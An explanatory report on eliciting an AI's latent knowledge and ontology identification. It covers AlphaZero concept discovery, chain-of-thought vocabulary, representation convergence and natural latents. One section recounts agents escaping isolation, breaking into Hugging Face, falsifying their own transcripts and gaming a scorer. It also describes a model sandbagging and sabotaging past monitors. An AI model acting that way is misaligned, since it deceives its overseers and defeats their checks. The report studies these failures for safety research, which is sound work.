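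The AI might also find it easier to make future people content than to earn anything for them in a competitive economy. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one. Suppose plan L earns the owner a fortune, while plan M persuades her to be happy with nothing. Her future self under M gives M 10 out of 10. Her future self under L learns about both plans from honest answers and gives M 3 and L 7. If the AI chooses a plan using the scores from her future self under L, it gains nothing by persuading her. But the judge may have different preferences from anyone who would live in the future she is judging, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge is a serious complication.

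### Where averaging goes wrong

To take the average, the AI has to work out what people would have thought if events had gone differently. This is relatively easy when the events are its own actions, because it has to predict the results of each option anyway. It is much harder when the events are choices made by an adversary or by the AI's own future copies. For example, the AI would have to work out what the man would have thought if the marketer had picked a different advertisement.

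Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as sophisticated as the marketer could work this out. It may be more likely that the AI knows somebody is trying to manipulate people but can't identify the particular actions that person considered. They hope the AI could use the same rough reasoning to predict both the effects of the manipulation and what would have happened without it. They call this plausible but far from certain, and think counterfactuals could remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation. The AI would also have to suspect that there is an adversary before it could protect anyone from one.

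Two manipulators may also want the same thing. Suppose two marketers both want the man to love paperclips, and each will succeed if the other fails. If the AI imagines a different choice by either marketer alone, the man still ends up loving paperclips, so the average doesn't reveal the manipulation. To detect it, the AI has to vary both choices at once. If a whole industry were pushing him the same way, the AI would have to imagine a rather different society.

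The atmosphere example shows that averaging can also favour the wrong opinions. People are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose that slightly different air does them no obvious harm but drives them mad, so slowly that an observer wouldn't notice. If the AI considers 1,000 kinds of air and people stay sane in only ten of them, most of the opinions it averages come from people who have gone mad. Ordinary air then looks like the paperclip advertisement, a rare condition that leads to unusual opinions.

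Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat the average as a presumption that other arguments can overturn, such as the argument that a particular situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They wouldn't give the same weight to whatever happens by default, because an adversary may have arranged it. The AI doesn't need to know how strange air causes madness, but it must avoid changing the air. If people's sanity depended on a condition they had no concept of, they couldn't ask the AI to preserve that condition and would have to rely on it to make few changes of any kind. Christiano and colleagues consider this a general danger of rapid technological change and not really an alignment problem, since nobody in the example is trying to drive people mad.

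Averaging also discounts good influences. If a friend gives the owner an excellent argument that she would have heard in only one future in a thousand, her new opinion gets as little weight as the love of paperclips. She can say in advance that she wants to hear her friend's arguments. But if she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, neither the average nor an honest answer to an ordinary question will settle which it is.

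### Doubts about the narrow aim itself

Some critics think that people will find it hard to keep their own future approval out of the process. A forecast of the world in thirty years might show unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. People today might be unable to tell whether this was progress, so they would naturally ask whether the people living then were happy with it. This is the question "Will I approve?" again, and it has the same weakness. The chain of delegation avoids that weakness only if people judge one short step at a time, and if each step is simple enough to judge from honest answers about food, safety and health. A single day probably would be simple enough. But over a decade of rapid change, somebody could alter people's values a little every day without any one day looking wrong.

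Critics also doubt that knowing all the facts would lead people to a single verdict. The same facts can lead someone to different conclusions depending on who explains them and in what order. Narrow elicitation avoids some of this problem, because the reporter never has to say how good an outcome is, and the order of explanation makes little difference to whether the diamond is in the vault. The problem returns when delegates use the answers to decide whom to trust. An AI that can choose among many honest ways of describing two candidates may be able to get the delegates to pick either one.

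Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) argues that the whole problem rests on an unclear notion of "knowledge", which may need a definition before anyone can solve the problem. Demski considers one from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which someone knows a fact if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true.

Demski tests this on a row of dominoes. A predictor sees someone push the first domino and knows that nothing is in the way, so it knows that the last one will fall. If somebody reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has seen only the push. A reading of Nozick that relies on such interventions implies that the predictor didn't know the last domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski prefers to ask how closely the reporter's answers are correlated with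 the facts, since people need a close correlation to trust the reporter. But the correlation has to hold after deployment as well as in training, and the human simulator's answers don't meet that condition.

Christiano and colleagues do without a definition because the known failures are easy to recognise. That works less well for the question about harm within five years. Suppose the predictor represents z and could work out that z will probably harm people, but has never done the calculation because its forecasts didn't require it. *ELK Thought Dump* notes that a reporter has to pass on only the consequences the predictor already knows, and that it is unclear how to specify how much extra reasoning this allows. If no extra reasoning is allowed, the reporter could be honest without giving the owner the figure of 0.72, and she would have no reason to prefer plan B.

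## Evidence on whether AI models use concepts humans lack

To test whether any real AI model contains a variable like z, researchers would have to find something the model uses, check that it isn't noise, and establish that people have no concept for it. Chess suits this work better than most subjects because programs play it far better than any person does, and centuries of books and recorded games give a fair idea of what people know about it.

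### What AlphaZero knew about chess

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing or thinking like a person. A 2022 study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the trained network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a position. So two very different learners can arrive at the same concepts when those concepts are useful for the task.

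In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction in the network's activations. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because what the stronger version had learned last was likely to be complex.

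In each position, AlphaZero's search compares many lines of play and chooses one. The method looks for a direction with few non-zero entries along which the chosen line's activations score higher than those of the rejected lines at every step. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and two steps of the chosen line gave (3, 5) and (4, 5) while a rejected line gave (1, 5) and (2, 6). The first number is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so it could represent the concept behind the plan. The second is ruled out because it is equal at one step and lower at the other.

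This produces many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and ones that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first by testing whether each concept could be taught to another AI. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

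The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. A candidate passed if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

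Passing the second filter shows that a concept is missing from a sample of human play, but people may still have the concept. A grandmaster might understand an idea and never get to use it, or reject it because it looks too risky.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles built from three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

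| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move gets the pawn to advance, which weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but loses if the pawn hasn't moved. Players learn to avoid such exchanges because a queen is usually counted as 9 points and the other two pieces as 6 together.

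Every part of this plan can be described in ordinary chess terms, but the grandmaster missed how the parts fit together. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have fixed habits about which ideas belong in which positions. They admit, though, that it isn't clear what this puzzle shares with the others that AlphaZero's network groups with it. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so he may have learned to apply something that nobody can yet put into words. Others found the positions "very complicated", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

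The study has no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues, who call the result a proof of concept, acknowledge that some of the improvement may so come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Players at this level already do that routinely, however.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, concluded that AlphaZero may know things people don't, but nothing that is ultimately beyond their grasp. That conclusion can only cover the concepts that reached the grandmasters, all of which had already passed a test of teachability. A concept that no student could learn from examples would have been among the 97.6% filtered out. The figure doesn't show how many such concepts there were, because familiar ideas and one-off patterns were filtered out too.

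The study gives fairly good evidence of concepts that the best human experts lacked but could begin to learn from a few examples. An overseer of the vault might be in a worse position, because she may not be a world champion in the relevant subject and the AI may have no incentive to show her worked examples.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". The fall in accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to find there, but not what replaces them. The deeper layers might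 use concepts of the network's own, or the network might have finished using "control of the centre" and begun converting the results into a move.

### Strange words in chains of thought

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described odd vocabulary in these texts. OpenAI's o3 and related models use words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" where no English speaker would, sometimes many times in a row. If models were developing concepts that people lack, the chain of thought would be a natural place for new words to appear.

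Most published examples are still readable. OpenAI gives one from an experimental model that was told not to write code for its intermediate calculations. The model considers writing code anyway, then reasons that "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and decides to obey. It also calls itself "Myself", as if that were a name. A reader may not know exactly what "vantage" adds, but can easily see that the reasoning is about whether somebody will check, and humans have a concept of being watched.

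Attempts to decode the vocabulary have been informal. One user put several of the odd words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user replaced them with other random words, o3 remarked on the nonsense, and the words visibly affected its answer. Another user reported the same result from a less careful test of GPT-5. This suggests that the odd words carry little content, at least when a user supplies them, since a word that stood for an important concept would probably have some effect on what the model did next.

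A more direct test would be to delete these words from a chain of thought while the model is still working and see whether its answers get worse. One researcher familiar with these transcripts thinks removing fifty repetitions of "marinade" probably wouldn't matter, but removing "Myself" might, because the model sometimes makes use of it. Apollo also found that foreign scripts make up 0.55% of the reasoning tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) of a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, against 0.016% for GPT-5. But people who read Chinese can understand a Chinese word in an English sentence, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using a concept humans lack.

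Unusual wording is an unreliable sign that a model is using concepts humans lack. A model could use "vantage" for something people already have a word for. It could also write "this option looks better" when it prefers the option because of a fact nobody could describe.

### Whether models converge on the same picture of the world

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if they have different designs and learn from different data (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). If models converge because their representations reflect the structure of the world, human concepts may be close to those representations too, and ontology mismatch should shrink as models get better.

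To test this, researchers give two models the same items and compare how each arranges them. One common measure counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. If the three items closest to "dog" are wolf, fox and cat in one model, and wolf, cat and horse in the other, the overlap is two out of three. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says it extends even to the human brain, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

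Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that increasing a network's size inflates its similarity scores. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and use the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600, so the best match tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's "dog" is paired with the other model's "bridge", and measuring how high the scores go when any agreement is accidental.

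After the correction, most of the convergence in how models arrange items overall disappeared. Different models, even image and text models, still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker claim that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the growth in whole-arrangement similarity because of how it treats the best match over layers. They think wider convergence remains an open question. They also point out that neighbour overlap, the basis of the original claim, is one of the weaker kinds of agreement between two models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more philosophical criticism that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation, and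 recommends studying what a representation does for the system that contains it.

Even if the strong version is true, it doesn't rule out z. Suppose one system places four items on a line at 0, 10, 30 and 70. A second system places them at the same points but adds a coordinate that is 1 when z is true and 0 when it is false. This changes the distances between items by at most about 0.05, so every item keeps the same neighbours in the same order. The two systems overlap perfectly, but only the second represents z. Similarly, the average overlap across thousands of items can be high even if the systems disagree completely about a few unusual ones, such as cases of sensor tampering.

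Two AI models could also agree on a concept that people lack. Most of the studies use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that, like the vault's predictor, must predict how actions change a situation.

Convergence makes it more plausible that a capable model contains something like the concept "diamond" for a reporter to find. Similarity scores alone can't determine whether that is enough to translate between the model's concepts and human ones.

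### What a language model can put into words

A more direct approach is to examine how much of a single model's thinking corresponds to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing each token, immediately or later in the text. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. When the activations point strongly along the "spider" direction, the model is disposed to say "spider" if the occasion arises. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that combinations of so few directions can form.

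Researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the J-space, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swapping the unstated middle step changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected in 70% of trials.

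The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance (a measure of how much they vary overall), but this doesn't show that people lack concepts for the other 90%. A large share of the variance can carry little of the meaning, just as a loud fan can account for most of the sound in a recording of someone talking and none of the words. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each unspoken middle step into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from leaking back into the J-space.

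However, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. When the researchers suppressed the J-space's strongest directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its translations and sonnets became worse than those of a smaller model.

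In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right point. This requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no number appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, the model answered "46", and the same kind of swap changed its answer to "65". Line length is an ordinary concept, but the model used it outside the J-space and did not have it ready to report until asked.

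Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model's features, the smaller patterns that another tool divides its activations into. Only a small fraction align with the J-space, and most of the others involve grammar and low-level bookkeeping. This is mildly reassuring, although a few exceptions could still matter a lot.

The lens might not reveal z, because it describes everything in terms of tokens, which come from human writing. Gurnee and colleagues say it misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, though they have some extensions for short phrases. It could miss a concept that no phrase names, or show it only as a set of loosely related words. For example, after reading only "shark", the model also has "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" active. People can guess what those words have in common, but they might not be able to if the common element were z.

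Some failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. One test swapped countries, months, animals and numbers across a range of questions. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may handle them in a similar space, along directions that don't match the words.

The findings are more encouraging for a scheming model than for a search, because scheming requires flexible multi-step reasoning, which in these models seems to rely largely on concepts that have names. In one model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But the intermediate steps in the reasoning tests, such as spiders and countries, were chosen because they have names, so the tests couldn't have detected reasoning that used a nameless concept. A predictor that only forecasts footage might not have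 anything like a vocabulary.

### Whether any known deception has been beyond description

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

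About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and wanted to convince the automated scorer that they had succeeded. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents' methods took considerable skill, but the falsehoods they tried to convey were simple claims that they had done the task properly and had taken actions they hadn't.

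The agents developed their own jargon, which sometimes confused the investigators. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer it was supposed to work out for itself, a meaning METR explains in one sentence. The investigators thought another term was the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. They also mark a few passages of reasoning whose meaning they weren't sure of. These passages could reflect a concept that people lack, but one would also expect passages like them in hurried notes between colleagues who share a lot of context.

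OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes tests in which testers told the model to deceive them. Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. It is also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and reports that it violates safety restrictions less often overall. The deception in these tests is easy to describe because the testers asked for it, and they could recognise it only because they knew what they had asked for.

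Anyone can understand the deception in both documents once it is explained, which is some evidence about how today's systems deceive. Ordinary tricks still get past the checks often enough that a system trying to pass a test has little need for tricks that rely on concepts humans lack.

It is much weaker evidence that no AI has misled people through facts they can't conceive, because of how a case gets into the record. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, investigate it, and write down what happened. If each case of such deception has a probability r of getting through all these steps, and there have been n cases, the probability that the record contains none of them is

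(1 − r)ⁿ

If r, the chance that a case leaves a trace investigators would recognise as something new, is zero, the record will be empty however many cases there have been. An empty record would then be no evidence about the number of cases. If r is 5%, the chance of an empty record after 20 cases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an empty record would be weak evidence against there having been 20 cases.

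The true value of r probably depends on what the deception is about. If an AI uses z to fool the camera, the record may eventually show that the diamond is missing and the picture was false, with no explanation. Investigators should therefore pay attention to failures that nobody can explain, though most will have ordinary causes. If the AI only leaves z out of an otherwise accurate report, there may be nothing to notice until harm occurs, and people may never connect the harm with the AI.

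The quality of investigations also matters. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine future incidents, including whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, and expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. If these agents had represented z, they would have had the same difficulty reporting it.

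Past cases could still be identified later. If people learn to recognise z in three years, they can use old transcripts and sensor logs to find out when it was present and what the AI did about it. This is only possible if someone has kept the logs, including the parts nobody could understand. METR's datasets were already missing a small fraction of the agents' communications a few weeks after the attack.

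## When one ontology can be translated into another

To answer honestly, a reporter needs a way to translate the AI's variables into human concepts. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correct translation. Researchers first encountered this problem while studying how to give an AI a goal.

### Goals that no longer refer to anything

A programmer has to state an AI's goal in terms of things the AI represents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers what happens if the AI later adopts a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things the goal mentions. Christiano and colleagues call this paper the first write-up of ontology identification they know of. De Blanc's suggested solution uses bisimulation, which roughly means pairing the states of the two models so that paired states always lead to paired states. Christiano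 and colleagues think this would fail in the worst case, though de Blanc doesn't claim that it would work there.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI with a deliberately simple goal: turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, because its amount is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article also assumes the AI has unlimited computing power, to set other difficulties aside. Even so, the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how to find them in the AI's model of the world.

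Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they build an AI that can consider only universes of indivisible atoms. In its code the number 6 stands for a carbon atom, so the AI measures diamond by counting 6s with bonds to exactly four other 6s. It then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it, and would go on wanting diamonds. The AI can't consider that explanation, and the simplest one it can consider is that a gigantic computer built from indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. The AI therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what the AI would do in ours.

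Letting the AI consider every possible program doesn't solve this. The program that best predicts the webcam might contain a detailed model of the world in a format nobody recognises. In Arbital's extreme example, the program simulates another universe, where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To find the diamonds, people would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope those thoughts include something like the concept of diamond. According to Arbital, milder versions of the problem are likely to come up long before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI will probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds first.

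John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is more general. An agent's model refers to many things the agent never observes directly, and Wentworth asks what, if anything, each corresponds to in the environment or in another model. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. Their own version is narrower than most earlier ones because it aims only at narrow elicitation.

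Some human concepts may have no correct mapping. Where a correct mapping exists, people may be unable to tell it from the wrong ones, and it may still leave out some of what the AI knows.

### A world of cells

Christiano and colleagues give an example, set in the Game of Life, in which a correct mapping certainly exists because they made up both world models. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The AI knows these rules and represents the world as cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are live in each 1,000 by 1,000 square.

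People have worked out a list of objects from the changing counts, including an A, which has size 4 and stays still, and a D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. They call a region "Active" if its count grows and shrinks randomly, and they know that Active regions emit a D on 2% of steps. They call anything else that stays still "Stable". Each lettered object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells, and a D is the pattern that players of the game call a glider.

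The AI starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys the rules. It discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far and rescales the rest. When asked whether a certain square contains a D at step 30, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that have this pattern in that square at that step. The human simulator works out which counts people would see in each history and what probability they would then give to a D being there. It then averages these human probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its history.

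The two can disagree when the square shows a steady count of five. A glider always has five live cells, and so does a boat, a pattern that never moves, so the count is the same for both until the glider reaches the edge of the square. Suppose the AI knows enough about how the grid began to narrow its history to two possibilities, one with a boat (probability 0.9) and one with a glider (probability 0.1). People have no word for a boat, and a steady five makes them 95% sure they are looking at a D.

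Direct translator: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Human simulator: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The translator needs only a dictionary from object names to cell patterns, but this dictionary can be longer than the whole human model. Suppose an object fills a square with 1,000 cells on each side. Recording which cells are live takes a million bits. People know only the object's size, which takes about 20 bits to record, and its movements and origin, which might take a few hundred more. The dictionary entry is then thousands of times as long as everything people know about the object. Checking for the pattern also takes time proportional to the number of cells, whereas Christiano and colleagues assume that the time for human inference grows more slowly. The human simulator doesn't need the dictionary, so it can be both shorter and faster than the translator, which is a problem for any training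 method that favours simple reporters. The example depends on the pattern having no short description. If a few lines of code could draw it, the dictionary would need only those lines.

For real concepts, nobody has invented both models in advance. Christiano and colleagues think of a correct translation as two links, one from the AI's variables to reality and one from reality to the human concept. If the human concept corresponds to nothing real, as with miasma, the second link is missing. Even "Active" and "Stable" map less neatly onto cells than the lettered objects do, since no single pattern of cells corresponds to either word.

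### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation exists. In its setting, two agents make the same predictions about some observable parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the variable, learning some of the parts doesn't help you predict the rest. Redundancy means that you can work out the variable from any one of the parts.

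Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale under the pedestal, both perfectly reliable. The two instruments agree because both readings depend on whether the diamond is present. Once you know that it is present, you can learn nothing more about the scale's reading from the camera. You can also find out from either instrument alone whether the diamond is present. "The diamond is present" therefore meets both conditions.

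To see why this guarantees a translation, let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts, L the first agent's natural latent, and M whatever the second agent uses to explain the connection between the parts. By redundancy, one rule f computes L from X₁ and another rule g computes it from X₂, so f(X₁) always equals g(X₂). Because M explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, they are independent once M is fixed, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so L has only one value for each value of M, and anyone who has M can compute L. If M is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that anyone who has L can compute M, so the two variables carry the same information.

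*Natural Latents* proves that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. Two examples show why redundancy is necessary. The second agent might use the camera's reading as its M, because the camera provides no new information once its reading is known. Another agent might use the scale's reading. L can be translated into both models only if it can be computed from the camera alone and from the scale alone.

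Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, but small deviations weaken the result only slightly. Suppose f(X₁) and g(X₂) agree with probability 1 − ε rather than always. Two independent quantities can't agree more often than the best single guess about one of them is right, so someone who knows M can guess f(X₁) correctly with probability at least 1 − ε.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and two people each see three separate tosses and use the majority to guess which kind of coin it is. Each is right with probability 0.972, and their guesses agree with probability 0.972² + 0.028², or about 0.946. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the two sets of tosses must therefore predict the first person's guess at least 94.6% of the time. With more tosses, this figure approaches 100%.

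Whether human concepts come close to meeting the conditions is an empirical question. *Natural Latents* gives two intuitive reasons to expect AI systems to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. These reasons are plausible for tables and diamonds, since you can tell where a table is from either half of it. The partial convergence between AI models described earlier is consistent with this expectation but doesn't test it.

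The result is also relevant to the AI that knew only about indivisible atoms. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory has variables that explain all the interactions between those parts, the old theory's natural latents are functions of the new variables. A programmer who defined carbon by such a natural latent could therefore expect the definition to still apply after the AI discovered the nucleus.

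Sensor tampering causes trouble because it breaks redundancy. Once a screen is in front of the camera, the camera shows a diamond whether or not there is one. If people chose different parts of the world, such as the two halves of the diamond, the diamond's location would meet the conditions again. A translation for "diamond" therefore probably exists, but the theorem doesn't provide it. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

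The theorem also implies that if z were a natural latent over parts of the world that people predict as well as the AI does, people's own variables would determine z. The definition might be very long, but z wouldn't be strictly beyond their concepts. So a fact that is strictly beyond them either isn't a natural latent or involves something the AI predicts better than people do. Many facts could still qualify, because people want a powerful AI mainly for things it predicts better than they do.

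### Translation by weighted sums

A translation that exists may be too complicated to use. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a simple kind. They treat an ontology as a function that takes any course of events and gives a list of numbers, one for how strongly each feature is present. In a linear ontology translation, every human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features. If λ̂(ξ) is the AI's list for a course of events ξ and λ(ξ) is the human list, the translation is a fixed table of weights Ψ such that

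Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

Some correct translations aren't linear. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. The AI has features a and b, each equal to 1 when its switch is up and 0 otherwise, and people have the feature "the light is on". The sum a + b is correct unless both switches are up, when it gives 2 instead of 0. No other weights work for all four switch positions. But if the AI has a third feature c, equal to 1 only when both switches are up, then a + b − 2c is always correct. A linear translation is therefore more likely to exist if the AI has a rich set of features.

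Lang and Forré use these translations to interpret feedback from people who misjudge what an AI has done. In a case adapted from one of theirs, an evaluator gives valid code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security flaw, but the trainers don't know these values. She sees a valid program, misses its flaw and scores it 2. The trainers can't tell from this score how much she dislikes flaws, because she didn't believe there was one. She then notices a flaw in another valid program and scores it −3. The trainers can now infer from the difference between the scores that she takes off 5 points for a flaw. If they know that she missed the flaw in the first program, they can correct its score to −3.

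The trainers can recover all her values in this way if the combinations of features she believes she has seen cover every combination that can occur. Lang and Forré prove that the trainers can also use a richer model instead of her exact list of features. This works if a linear translation turns both the model's features and its account of her beliefs into hers, and if her feedback is enough to remove the ambiguity in the richer model too.

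They point out that sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's activations into features people can interpret, work in a very similar way. They therefore suggest taking the richer model from a large AI model, though the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiment. Their framework also assumes that everything the evaluator cares about is already among her features, even if she can't always tell when a feature is present. If z isn't among her features, the framework treats it as something she doesn't care about, even if she would object to it once she understood it.

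### How many dictionaries would fit

If a correct dictionary exists, people still have to recognise it. Even if training could guarantee a reporter that looks up each word in a dictionary and truthfully reports whether the AI's internal state makes the sentence true, that reporter might use the wrong dictionary.

Suppose a robber has left a fake on the pedestal and has the diamond in his bag. The AI represents both stones correctly, but the footage fools people into labeling "The diamond is on the pedestal" as true. The sentence is false under the correct dictionary, but true under one that swaps "diamond" and "fake", so the swapped dictionary fits the label better. With that dictionary, the reporter reads the AI's state accurately but still tells people that the diamond is safe.

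This worry has a more general version in logic. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Logicians can build such interpretations out of numbers, and a large network might contain enough material to build something similar. People's answers could then be true under an interpretation unrelated to what the network represents.

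Correct labels can fit a wrong translation. The rules of the Game of Life work the same way in a mirror, so if people could see the count for only one square, a dictionary that swapped "left half" and "right half" would fit the rules and every count they saw. If they could also see the neighbouring squares, a glider exiting to the left would raise the count on that side and reveal the mistake.

The real world has few perfect symmetries, so enough questions should eliminate the wrong dictionaries, though how well this works depends on the dictionary's length. Suppose a dictionary consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, people have 300 test questions, and a wrong dictionary gets each question right with probability ½. The expected number of wrong dictionaries that pass every test is then at most 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁵⁰, or practically zero. If the dictionary consists of 1,000 choices, the expected number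 is about 2⁷⁰⁰, and more questions help only if people know the answers. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where identifying the human concepts takes a longer description than the predictor itself, because a reporter could then invent the structure people were looking for.

Christiano and colleagues would also look at why a dictionary passes. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. The correct dictionary fits this expectation because two of the predictor's own variables are related in the same way, whereas the human simulator fits it because it searches for a consistent story about the footage.

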